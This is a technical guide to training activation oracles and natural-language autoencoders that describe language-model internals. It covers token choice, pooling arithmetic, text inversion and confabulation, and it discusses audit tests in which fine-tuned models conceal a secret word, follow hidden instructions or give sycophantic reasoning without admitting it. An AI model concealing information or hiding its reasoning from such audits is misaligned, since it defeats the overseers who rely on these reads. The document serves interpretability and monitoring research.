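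Torrielli and colleagues recommend starting with the end of the input and the template tokens between the input and the reply. Their selected signals were higher on these template tokens than on the input in three of the four datasets, but this doesn't show that explanations from the template tokens were more relevant. On Liars' Bench, the signals were lower on the template tokens than on the input, yet explanations from the template tokens were relevant more often (3.6% versus 0.9% for Gemma, 4.2% versus 2.2% for Llama). The best individual template token also varied between models, so a pilot should test several.

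### A first position for each kind of question

These are starting points for a pilot. Where the table gives a range of tokens, the builder should sample positions within it.

| The question is about | First position to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| an instruction or persona given earlier | the user message after it, with the instruction masked | attention can carry the instruction there, and its own words are out of reach |
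| the tone or content of the coming reply | the marker that opens the assistant's turn | it follows the whole prompt and is the same token in every example |
| a word or fact the model is concealing | the opening marker, then the end of the user message | the word is often readable before the reply, and the text doesn't contain it |
| the sentiment or truth of a passage | one of the last few tokens, after the decisive word | the vector can reflect the whole passage, and varying the token avoids brittle reading |
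| a fact about a named entity | the last token of the name | it is the first position with access to the full name |
| the rhyme of the next line | the last word of the current line, then the line break | all the models tested used the last word, but only some used the line break |
| an instruction hidden in a document | the user message after the hidden text, with that text masked | tokens inside the hidden text are easier to read but give away its words |
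| deception across a conversation | several positions in the user messages, template tokens and reply | no single position has to contain all the evidence |
| how narrow fine-tuning changed a model | the first 5 to 10 tokens, as differences from the original model | the trace is usually strongest there, and subtraction removes much of what the models share |

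## Supplying one activation, a sequence or an average

After choosing a layer and a range of tokens, the builder must decide how many vectors from that range to give the decoder, and whether to merge them first. The table compares the options for a 50-token text. Its last column assumes vectors from Qwen3-8B, which each contain 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes per number.

| Input | Vectors supplied | What reaches the decoder | Storage for a million examples |
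|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | whatever attention has brought to that position | 8 GB |
| A short window | 5, for example | a few neighbouring positions, in order | 41 GB |
| Every token | 50 | all positions, in order | 410 GB |
| Mean or maximum | 1 | a summary of all positions, without their order | 8 GB |

Recomputing the activations during training avoids storing them, but each vector still takes up a placeholder in the decoder's prompt. LatentQA supplies activations for every token of the captured part, as does *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which gives an activation oracle one layer-18 vector per token.

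### The arithmetic of averaging

Whether a mean helps depends on how many of the tokens carry the answer. Suppose a reader has to distinguish formal from casual replies using one direction in activation space. At a token that carries the signal, the two classes differ by $s$ on average. Unrelated causes add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each token, so the signal-to-noise ratio at a token that carries the signal is $s/\sigma$.

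Now average $n$ tokens, of which $k$ carry the signal. The difference between the classes shrinks to $ks/n$, because the other tokens contribute nothing to it. The noise shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, because independent errors partly cancel. The ratio for the mean is therefore

$$\frac{ks/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

If only one of 50 tokens carries the signal, averaging divides that token's signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. If all 50 carry it, averaging multiplies the ratio by about 7. The mean has the same ratio as a single signal-carrying token when about 7 of the 50 carry the signal.

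Another way to combine tokens is to score each one separately and keep the highest score. The next table gives the ROC AUC for two cases, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Case | One token with the signal | Mean of 50 | Highest of 50 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token has a strong signal ($s/\sigma = 3$) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| All 50 have a weak signal ($s/\sigma = 0.5$) | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

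Taking the maximum score across tokens works better than taking the mean when the signal is rare, but not as well as reading the right token directly. The highest of 50 pure noise scores is usually more than two standard deviations above average, so it is often comparable to the real signal's score.

The maximum is awkward to use because a decoder takes a vector rather than a score. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately produces a vector that the target model would probably never produce, since its 4,096 numbers may come from dozens of different tokens. A safer method is to score the tokens with a probe and supply the highest-scoring token's vector unchanged.

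The assumption of independent noise is optimistic, since tokens from the same text share a topic and a style. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.1, averaging 50 tokens reduces it by a factor of only 2.9, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than a factor of 3.2. A signal present in only one of the 50 tokens then shrinks relative to the noise by a factor of 17 instead of 7.

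The spikes at attention sinks can also dominate a mean. If the first vector in a 50-token sequence is 50 times as long as each of the others, it outweighs the other 49 combined. Rescaling the mean before injection doesn't help, because the spike still makes up most of the vector. Leaving out such tokens, or scaling every vector to the same length before averaging, avoids this.

### What averaging does to word order

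The mean of a set of vectors doesn't depend on their order. In models like Qwen3 and Llama-3, the token embeddings contain no information about position, so before the first layer "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have exactly the same mean. At higher layers the means differ, because attention has added information from earlier words to each vector. For example, the vector at "man" depends on whether "bit" came before it. The mean at these layers therefore keeps some of what the target model has computed about word order.

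Averaging can lose a lot of information when the answer depends on the most recent words. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared pooling methods for predicting the next token of simple stories with five models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B. The right token was among the top ten predictions 82% to 91% of the time with the last token's vector, and 38% to 61% of the time with the mean. This test favours the last token, since language models learn to predict the next token from that vector. Even so, a mean is a poor input for questions about who did what to whom, or about what the target model will write next.

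### Measured comparisons of pooling methods

Most comparisons use linear probes. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, trained a separate probe for each of 19 pooling rules and 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and hedging. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. These are the ROC AUCs for six of the rules, averaged over the properties:

| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
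|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (based on windows) | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last 16 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first token did no better than guessing, and the other rules had similar average scores. The last token scored higher than the mean on Llama but lower on the other two models. The average scores understate the differences between rules because six properties were easy under almost any rule and five were hard under every rule. On the remaining properties, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

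The five hard properties include causation and contrast, which depend on a few words such as "because" or "but". Agarwal concludes that the chosen layers don't represent these properties well. But some scores for these properties were around 0.4, clearly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the test. The negative examples were the same passages with the marker words removed. If the cross-validation put one version of a passage in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe could recognise the passage and give it the wrong label. Whether or not this happened, the results are weak evidence about rare signals, for which the arithmetic predicts the largest differences between pooling rules.

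*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in company-related text. Max pooling worked best for social and governance content, and the last token worked best for environmental content, the easiest of the three. According to the paper, averaging did worse because it dilutes signals that are active in only a few tokens. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) also got poor results from averaging, probably because the mean included too many uninformative tokens.

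In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm, a property that depends on the whole conversation. The mean and two weighted averages across tokens did best, and the last token was consistently poor. One of the weighted averages learns which tokens to emphasise, but it did only slightly better than the plain mean. Taking the maximum came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues, where the label may depend on specific words.

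Averaging over a short window is a compromise, with mixed results. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) averaged the activations of the last 5 or 10 tokens in two large models. At middle layers, this was often as good as using the last token alone on one dataset, and sometimes slightly better. On the other dataset, it was less stable and often worse.

A reader also has to be trained on the kind of input it will receive. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in every comparison, but the probe's direction was learned only from last tokens and then applied to every token. The paper attributes the loss to this mismatch and draws no conclusion about probes trained on all tokens. A decoder trained on single vectors could fail on a mean for the same reason, so anyone who wants to use means should include them in the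 training data.

These studies support the general pattern in the arithmetic, but none of them used a decoder that answers questions, and the best pooling rule for such a decoder could be different. A decoder that receives every vector can also learn its own weighting through attention, so there is much less reason to pool in advance.

### One token against the full sequence

Karvonen and colleagues compared single vectors with full sequences as inputs to the same activation oracles. For each single vector, they chose the position where they judged the relevant information was likely to be concentrated. The questions in PersonaQA, the fourth test in the table, are about invented people whose details the target model learned through fine-tuning.

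| Test | Single position | Better input |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | the marker that opens the assistant's turn | single token |
| User Gender | the marker that opens the assistant's turn | full sequence |
| Secret Side Constraint | the last token of the tag for the hidden constraint | full sequence |
| PersonaQA | the last token of the person's name | full sequence |

On Taboo, a decoder trained only on the system-prompt questions from LatentQA reached 21.6% accuracy with the single token, compared with 4.4% with the full sequence.

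The full sequence includes the marker's vector, so it contains at least as much information as the marker alone, and the decoder must have been worse at using it. The wording of the oracle's question, "What is the secret word in this text?", is one possible reason. Given the vectors of the whole prompt, a decoder may look for a word in the prompt itself, which never contains the secret. With only the marker's vector, it has much less text to search. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

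They note that Pan and colleagues trained their original LatentQA decoder only on full sequences, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture of single and multiple vectors. The jump to 21.6% therefore doesn't show that the original decoder would also improve with a single token.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend the full sequence as a default. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no correct answers to test token positions against, so a method that depends on finding the best one is hard to use. Their results also support including both single activations and full sequences in a training dataset.

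Bauer and colleagues measured the effect of a longer window on a task about backtracking, where the decoder has to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to revise its reasoning. The original activation oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from the last 50. With about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better. Bauer and colleagues think the relevant information is spread over tens of tokens, so a test with one activation makes the decoder look worse than it is. They also found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied.

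Whether the positions were next to each other didn't seem to matter. Bauer and colleagues supplied a random subset of positions instead of a continuous window and saw no significant change in their evaluations. For long texts, a builder can therefore try a sample of positions before using all of them.

### How a long input lets the decoder rebuild the text

A longer input also makes it easier for the decoder to reconstruct the text given to the target model and answer from that text. This is text inversion, and it can produce correct answers without using anything the target model inferred. For example, a decoder that recovers "Italy" and supplies "euro" from its own knowledge would give the same answer even if the target model had never learned Italy's currency.

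Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether existing benchmarks can detect whether a verbalization method conveys privileged information, meaning information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They argue that if a model without activations can answer a benchmark's questions from the text, the questions don't require privileged information. If the activations also contain enough information to rebuild the text, a decoder could be answering from the text too.

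For the first part, they used the entity facts on which Pan and colleagues had evaluated LatentQA. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the original text and the question, with no activations, and compared its answers with those of a LatentQA decoder based on the same model. For the second part, they trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. They then gave the ordinary model the reconstructed text and the question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

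| Fact | LatentQA decoder, all activations | Original text, no activations | Text rebuilt from all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Food and its country | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's company | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The three averages are the same. With Ministral-8B, another open model, the decoder averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. Untrained patching averaged 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral, much worse than the text-only model in both cases.

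On Llama, however, the decoder was significantly better than the text-only model at naming an athlete's position and sport. Li and colleagues write that inversion always did better when both methods used only layer 15, but their figures show the decoder ahead on these two tasks at that layer too. The decoder's lead could be a sign of information beyond the text, or it could come from the scoring, which counts an answer only if it appears in the first 20 tokens. The decoder learned in training to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up the 20 tokens on an introduction.

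The reconstructions were nearly perfect when the inverter had every vector. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences and is 100 for identical texts, was 95. From the last token's vector alone, Llama scored 6 and T5-Base, a smaller model with a separate encoder, scored 13. In two examples, T5-Base's single-vector reconstructions kept the structure and general subject but got details wrong. One changed a US release date from May 2003 to September 2003, and the other replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium in a passage about a team's move. With every vector, the inverter recovered both phrases almost word for word.

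Rough reconstructions can be enough to answer some questions. Given T5-Base's reconstructions, the ordinary model named the right currency 44% of the time and the right company 39% of the time, compared with 31% and 32% for patching. It did far worse than patching on athletes and constellations. However, the patching figures are unstable. Patching's average on Llama rose from 38% to 49% when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel across several GPUs.

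These experiments show that text inversion is enough to get the scores on this benchmark, but not that LatentQA decoders work that way. A decoder that reads "euro" directly from the vectors would get the same questions right, so the benchmark can't distinguish the two explanations. Li and colleagues also used short inputs and models of about 8 billion parameters, and a long document may be harder to rebuild.

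### Single-token examples as a partial remedy

Karvonen and colleagues supply only one vector in two-thirds of their classification examples, because a decoder with the full sequence can solve many of the tasks by text inversion. Half of the context-prediction examples also have a single vector, so a little over half of the whole dataset does.

Li and colleagues' reconstructions suggest that supplying a single vector makes verbatim recovery much harder. It does less to prevent recovery of the gist, which is often enough to answer a classification question. For example, one film review in the training data reads "contains no wit, only labored gags". A decoder that recovers only "a complaint about a bad comedy" can still say that the review is negative. A single vector protects best when the answer depends on a specific name or number, since the inverters lost those details.

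Half of the context-prediction examples in the same dataset train the decoder to recover earlier text from later activations, which is useful for text inversion. Adding context prediction still improved most of the results on secrets and fine-tuned facts, so practice at recovering text can also help a decoder read other information.

LatentQA masks the tokens that give away the answer, which can be done even when the decoder is given a longer input. For example, a decoder can receive 50 vectors from the user's message and none from the instruction that the question is about.

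### When text inversion matters

Text inversion isn't a problem when the text doesn't contain the answer. Even a perfectly rebuilt Taboo prompt doesn't include the secret word, so a decoder that reliably names the word must be getting it from something other than the prompt's text. Inversion can also be the purpose of a method. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to turn the last token's vector into text, without any question, to find out what the vector contains.

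It is also acceptable when the question is whether a position still contains information about earlier text. If a decoder names the pirate from the vector at "sky", attention must have carried the persona there, even if the decoder only recovered the word "pirate". Li and colleagues accept the entity benchmark for this purpose because it can detect whether the model has lost information about the input during processing.

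A score meant to show what the target model believes or knows is meaningless if the captured text is enough to answer the question. For example, one training question for activation oracles asks whether the statement "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true. A decoder can reconstruct the sentence and answer from its own knowledge of geography. Its accuracy would then measure that knowledge, and its answer would be the same even if the target model believed the statement.

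Text inversion can also make a layer sweep misleading. Li and colleagues repeated the reconstruction at layer 7, and accuracy from the rebuilt text was within 2 percentage points of the layer-15 result on every task. A sweep that uses questions answerable from the rebuilt text could therefore show similar accuracy at both layers, even if the target model's own judgement were readable at only one. A builder can reduce this risk by marking which questions someone could answer from the captured tokens alone, then using only the others to choose the layer.

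## When the captured activation does not contain the answer

A training example can pair a sensible question and a true answer with activations from which no reader could infer that answer. This probably happens often when a builder captures activations at random. Torrielli and colleagues generated explanations for every token of their audit conversations, and on three of the four datasets, the explanations were about the threat at only 1.3% to 30% of positions. The autoencoder may have missed the information in some of the remaining vectors, but a dataset that asks about the threat at every position would still include many unanswerable examples.

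### What the loss rewards

Take one question $q$ and one activation $a$. Let $p(y \mid a, q)$ be how often $y$ is the correct answer for that pair, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the decoder assigns to it. The average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid a,q)\,\ln \pi(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the activation, and no decoder can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is zero only when they match, so training pushes the decoder towards $\pi(y) = p(y \mid a, q)$.

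If the activation $a$ contains no information about the answer $y$ beyond what the question $q$ provides, $p(y \mid a, q)$ equals $p(y \mid q)$. The decoder then minimises its loss by learning how often each answer follows the question. The same happens when the activation contains the answer in a form that the decoder can't learn to read. The loss doesn't train the decoder to withhold an answer in either case.

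### Two datasets with 60% recoverable answers

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and the activations fully determine 60% of them. The other 40% can't be recovered from the activations. The effect on the decoder depends on whether it can tell which answers are recoverable.

It can do so if, for example, all the unrecoverable examples come from layer 9, all the others come from layer 18, and the prompt states the layer. The decoder then learns to answer the layer-18 examples with certainty and gives "yes" and "no" 50% each on the rest. Its mean loss is

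$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times \ln 2 = 0.277$$

Sometimes the decoder can't tell which activations contain the answer. Suppose the builder captures activations halfway through film reviews and asks the decoder whether the final verdict is favourable. Every vector looks like praise or criticism, but in 40% of the reviews the verdict is unrelated to the first half. Among the vectors that look like praise, 60% come from reviews whose verdict matches the first half and is therefore favourable. The other 40% split evenly into 20% favourable and 20% unfavourable. "Yes" is correct for 80% of these vectors, so the decoder's confidence can't usefully exceed 0.8.

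| | Decoder can tell the groups apart | Decoder can't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, recoverable examples | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the correct answer, unrecoverable examples | 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2, equally often |
| Mean loss | 0.277 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is the same in both datasets, but the second decoder is less useful. It is underconfident where the activation determines the answer and overconfident where it doesn't, so its probabilities don't show which answers to trust. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because 0.8 is the correct probability for this dataset.

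### How a frequency becomes a specific answer

Decoders often use greedy decoding, which outputs the most probable token at each step. Suppose pizza is the favourite food of 20% of the people in a dataset, and each of 80 other foods is the favourite of 1%. Given a vector with no information about food, a well-trained decoder assigns "pizza" a probability of 20%, and greedy decoding outputs "pizza" every time. The output doesn't show that this answer has an 80% chance of being wrong.

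Uncertainty can be even harder to detect in longer answers. If a decoder guesses a historical figure's first name, it may then predict the surname with near certainty. Most tokens in the answer will have a high probability, although the whole answer depends on one guess.

Sampling several answers can reveal this kind of guess. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word in Taboo ten times per item and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This left 19.4% of the items but raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence. For free-text answers, agreement over twenty samples gave the best-calibrated estimates. When the user could list the possible answers in advance, scoring each one directly worked best. Asking the oracle to state its confidence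 as a number gave no useful signal.

Agreement between samples can't show that the decoder is guessing when the question alone makes one answer very likely. If the decoder gives "pizza" a probability of 90% without any information from the activation, at least eight of ten samples will agree on it 93% of the time. We can only tell where the agreement came from by asking the same question without an informative activation and comparing the answers.

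### PersonaQA: facts that the target knows but the oracle rarely recovers

Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA to test whether a decoder can report facts that the target model learned in training but the captured text doesn't mention. Their dataset isn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They shuffled these attributes between people so that a name gives no cultural clue, then fine-tuned target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person.

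In the test, the fine-tuned target processes only "My name is" and the person's name. The oracle receives the activations from every token and answers questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The oracle was trained only on activations from the model before fine-tuning.

| Model that answers | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned target | open question in text | over 80% |
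| Fine-tuned target | yes/no question in text | about 55% |
| Untrained reader, open models | activations of the name prompt, open question | about 5% |
| Activation oracle, open models | activations of the name prompt, open question | about 14% |
| Activation oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | activations of the name prompt, open question | 35% |

One explanation is that the capture misses the facts. A target model that can answer a question about Maria Silva's favourite food doesn't necessarily retrieve the food whenever it processes her name. The question may trigger the retrieval, and the name prompt doesn't contain one. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* provides some support for this. It describes an oracle with about 1/600th as many trainable parameters, whose accuracy on open questions was 6.8% with the default capture and 11.5% when the author primed the target before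 collecting the activations. The oracle was the same, so the different text must have made the facts easier to read.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the target's knowledge is brittle. It nearly disappears when the question changes from open to yes/no, so the activations may not encode it robustly. Li and colleagues' linear probe results support this. On a related dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, the probes averaged only 25% accuracy on people left out of the probes' training. Always giving the most common answer would score at least 10%, so the probes found little.

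The decoder also accounts for part of the shortfall. On the open models, accuracy rose from 5% to 14% as Karvonen and colleagues added training data. The activations were unchanged, so at least some of the answers that the weaker decoders missed were recoverable from the activations. Claude Haiku 3.5's higher score is harder to interpret because the target, the training method and the prompt format all differed.

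The capture seems to be the main problem, though nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to capture at the end of "Maria Silva's favorite food is", where the target has to retrieve the answer, and compare the oracle's accuracy with its accuracy from the name alone.

#### A 60% score without activations

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also answered yes/no questions about the invented people. On Llama and Qwen, they did better than the fine-tuned targets, which suggested that the oracles could use information the targets had trouble using. However, *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports that the published Qwen3-8B oracle scored 60% without any activations, which is already above the target's 55%.

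The post lists 69% as the original score with activations, but its author warns that this isn't directly comparable with the 60%, and suspects a bug in the published code that makes the "no" cases vary from run to run. The 60% might come from that bug or from the way the test chooses false attributes. If true attributes tend to be common ones such as football, a model can beat chance by answering "yes" for any common attribute. In either case, 50% is the wrong baseline for this test. The smaller oracle did fall to chance without activations, so the problem doesn't affect every decoder equally.

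#### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

Li and colleagues found more direct evidence that decoders fill in missing information from their own weights. In one version of PersonaQA, names and attributes follow real cultural associations, and a LatentQA decoder named the right country for 72% of people. When the facts were shuffled, accuracy fell to 3%. The decoder's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the activations came from a target model trained on the shuffled facts.

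The reverse experiment paired a decoder trained on the invented biographies with a target that had not been trained on them. The decoder still scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. It could guess some answers correctly when there were few possibilities, but its score can't reflect the target's knowledge.

### How natural language autoencoders are trained

In a natural language autoencoder, the model that describes activations is called the verbalizer, and the one that predicts them from the descriptions is the reconstructor. For the warm start on Claude's summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut the text snippets at random points and also train the reconstructor to predict each activation from its summary. At this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. The main training then works as follows:

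1. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of a new vector.
2. The reconstructor predicts the vector from each description. A smaller squared error earns the verbalizer a higher reward.
3. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor keeps training on the same pairs.
4. The cycle repeats with new vectors, and the share of variance explained rises to between 60% and 80%.

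A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-started version. The reward depends only on reconstruction, so without the warm start and this penalty, the descriptions would not have to be readable English.

The teacher that writes the first descriptions receives no text after the captured position, because the snippet ends there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also describes the summaries as covering the text that precedes the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a slightly different account, in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about for each of about 500,000 snippets. In both accounts, the teacher receives text but no activations.

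The cut-off stops the summary from describing later text, which couldn't be recovered from the vector. But the summary may still include a name or date from 50 tokens earlier that a single vector doesn't retain in readable form. The verbalizer would then learn to write a plausible name, just as a decoder learns to guess "pizza". The penalty for drifting may help preserve this habit during later training.

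### Confabulation and the reconstruction reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a major limitation is confabulation, in which an explanation makes fluent, specific claims that the activation doesn't support. These claims often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, when the text is about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several adjacent tokens are more likely to be true.

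In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how unsupported claims changed as they trained autoencoders on three open models. They used a language model to check each claim against the source text, and also counted writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. Unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index combining the two was between 0.78 and 0.96.

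For four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This measure is harsh on a method meant to reveal unstated thoughts, because it counts even a correct claim about the target model's plans as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. But many of the claims were simply wrong. For example, one text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

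Another language model could still use the explanations to answer classification questions about the source text with 79% to 86% accuracy. Training added false details to the explanations, but it also added useful ones that helped distinguish closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

Lek and colleagues blame the reward, which favours any wording that helps the reconstructor. They also show mathematically that it ignores some true information. The vectors have length 1, so for an activation $H$, an explanation $z$ and a prediction $u$, the lowest expected error is

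$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|H-u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[H \mid z] \rVert$$

An explanation affects this error only through the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the expected error is still 2, the same as with no explanation. A verbalizer that can determine only the axis and guesses "right" or "left" at random also has an expected error of 2. In this example, an honest partial answer earns the same expected reward as a specific guess.

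Flow-NLA instead has the reconstructor remove noise from the activation with the help of the explanation. An explanation that rules out "up" and "down" now helps the reconstructor, because a noisy vector may otherwise seem compatible with them. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, slowed the growth of unsupported claims, and produced fewer writing defects. Changing only the reward can't add information to an activation, so the improvement suggests that the training signal causes at least part of the confabulation.

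#### Three reasons why information fails to appear

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why an autoencoder might not report something useful, and each would affect scores differently during training.

| Reason | Pattern in their experiments |
|---|---|
| The activation doesn't contain it | scores for a blog author's age, and for whether a hint caused a wrong answer, stopped improving early and didn't respond to extra layers or positions |
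| The activation contains it, but the reward doesn't favour it | scores for mathematical methods and a book's historical period rose early, then fell while reconstruction kept improving |
| The reward favours it, but the verbalizer hasn't learned it yet | scores for secret words and injected concepts improved for most of the training |

These patterns suggest that the activation lacks the answer, but a flat score can also mean that none of the verbalizers learned to read it. The distinction is useful to a builder because only a missing answer calls for a different capture or question.

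### Oracles on safety tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested published Qwen3 oracles on questions unlike their training data. The oracles scored at or near chance on three tasks where text inversion can't help. They failed in a fourth way in a case study of topics censored in Chinese models.

| Task | Result | Likely source of the failure |
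|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target writes it | the same few numbers for every problem | capture or decoder |
| Detect reasoning that justifies an answer the user wanted without mentioning the user | no reliable distinction from ordinary reasoning | decoder, at least in part |
| Say what the target is confused about in a puzzle with missing information | failed to identify it | the question or the capture |
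| Find out what the target knows about censored topics | the oracle's own knowledge dominated | decoder |

The repeated numbers in the arithmetic task are consistent with the oracle guessing by frequency, but they don't show why it had to guess. The target model may not have computed the result yet, or the oracle may have failed to read it from the activations. A probe on the same activations would help distinguish these cases.

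Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor results on the second task largely to the bias towards "No" that they found in their sycophancy test. The activations in that task contained at least part of the answer.

The puzzle may be unanswerable from any activation. In the version that Bauer and colleagues adapted for AObench, the target model lacks a key piece of information but doesn't recognise the gap. If the model doesn't represent the gap, choosing a different layer or position can't reveal it. A builder could instead ask what the model is assuming, which its activations are more likely to reflect.

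### Learning to ignore a concept that is always present

A decoder can also fail when the captured activation does contain the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows this with copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to use a secret word without revealing it. The study compared three kinds of oracle, which differed in the model that supplied their training activations. These are the results for models that gave helpful hints and had been fine-tuned only on the secret-word game:

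| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| a model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| a model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the model under study was by far the worst at recovering that model's secret word, although one would expect it to read that model best. It often still recovered other models' words. For models trained to refuse requests for the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

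All three oracles received activations from the same target models, so the capture can't explain why one of them failed to name the concept. Probes could still detect the concept inside that oracle, and further tests showed that its middle-to-late layers suppressed it. The problem was therefore in how the oracle produced answers, which it probably learned from its training data.

The training loss may explain why a decoder omits something the activation contains. If every training activation contains a trace of "moon" but the answers are about film reviews and neighbouring text, the trace never helps to predict an answer. Mentioning the moon would usually increase the loss, so the decoder learns to leave it out. Training on activations from several models, with questions about what differs between them, might prevent this, but the study doesn't show that it would.

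### Rewriting answers to fit the capture point

The simplest way to remove an unrecoverable answer is to replace it with one that requires less information. These examples keep the question and limit the answer to what the captured text can support.

| Captured text ends at | Question | Original answer | Answer that fits the capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine you are a" | How will the assistant speak? | like a pirate | as a persona that the prompt hasn't named yet |
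| "slow, overlong", in a review that ends in praise | Is the review favourable? | yes | it is critical so far |
| a single token well after a king's name | Which ruler does the text discuss? | the king's name | a ruler of that dynasty, if tests recover only the dynasty |

For questions about the text so far, the builder can hide everything after the last captured token from whoever writes the answer. This prevents the first two errors, but the third requires a test on the activations themselves.

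Bauer and colleagues provide the best evidence that better-matched questions help. Their principle, which they call solvability, is that the decoder should be able to work out the answer from the activations. Their questions about the target's own reasoning produced the largest single gain on AObench. All their changes together raised the score on their separate measure of answer specificity from 0.076 to 0.205.

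The new dataset differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of solvability. It used a newer model to write the questions, avoided questions that are easy to answer from nearby text, and replaced invented dialogues with the target model's own reasoning. Hallucinations became more frequent at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. They advise manually reading samples of the data, because language models are not very good at writing or judging questions for oracles.

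Asking for too little detail can also make descriptions uninformative. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a language model could verify and a penalty for false ones. When they used these only for the last 50 training steps, the claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was reduced sensitivity to injected concepts. When they used them throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A dataset that answers every difficult question with a vague phrase like "something about history" could have a similar effect.

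### Adding "cannot be determined" answers

Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often answer despite low confidence because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. An obvious remedy is to add training examples whose correct answer is "cannot be determined from these activations". No published work seems to have tested this on activation oracles, so the loss argument is the only support for it for now.

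In the first 60% dataset, the decoder can identify the unrecoverable examples. Relabelling them "cannot be determined" would teach it to abstain on them, and the loss could fall from 0.277 to zero. In the second dataset, an activation that looks like "yes" would be labelled "yes" 60% of the time and "cannot be determined" 40%, so greedy decoding would still output "yes" every time. Abstention training therefore helps only if something in the activation or the prompt shows that the answer is missing.

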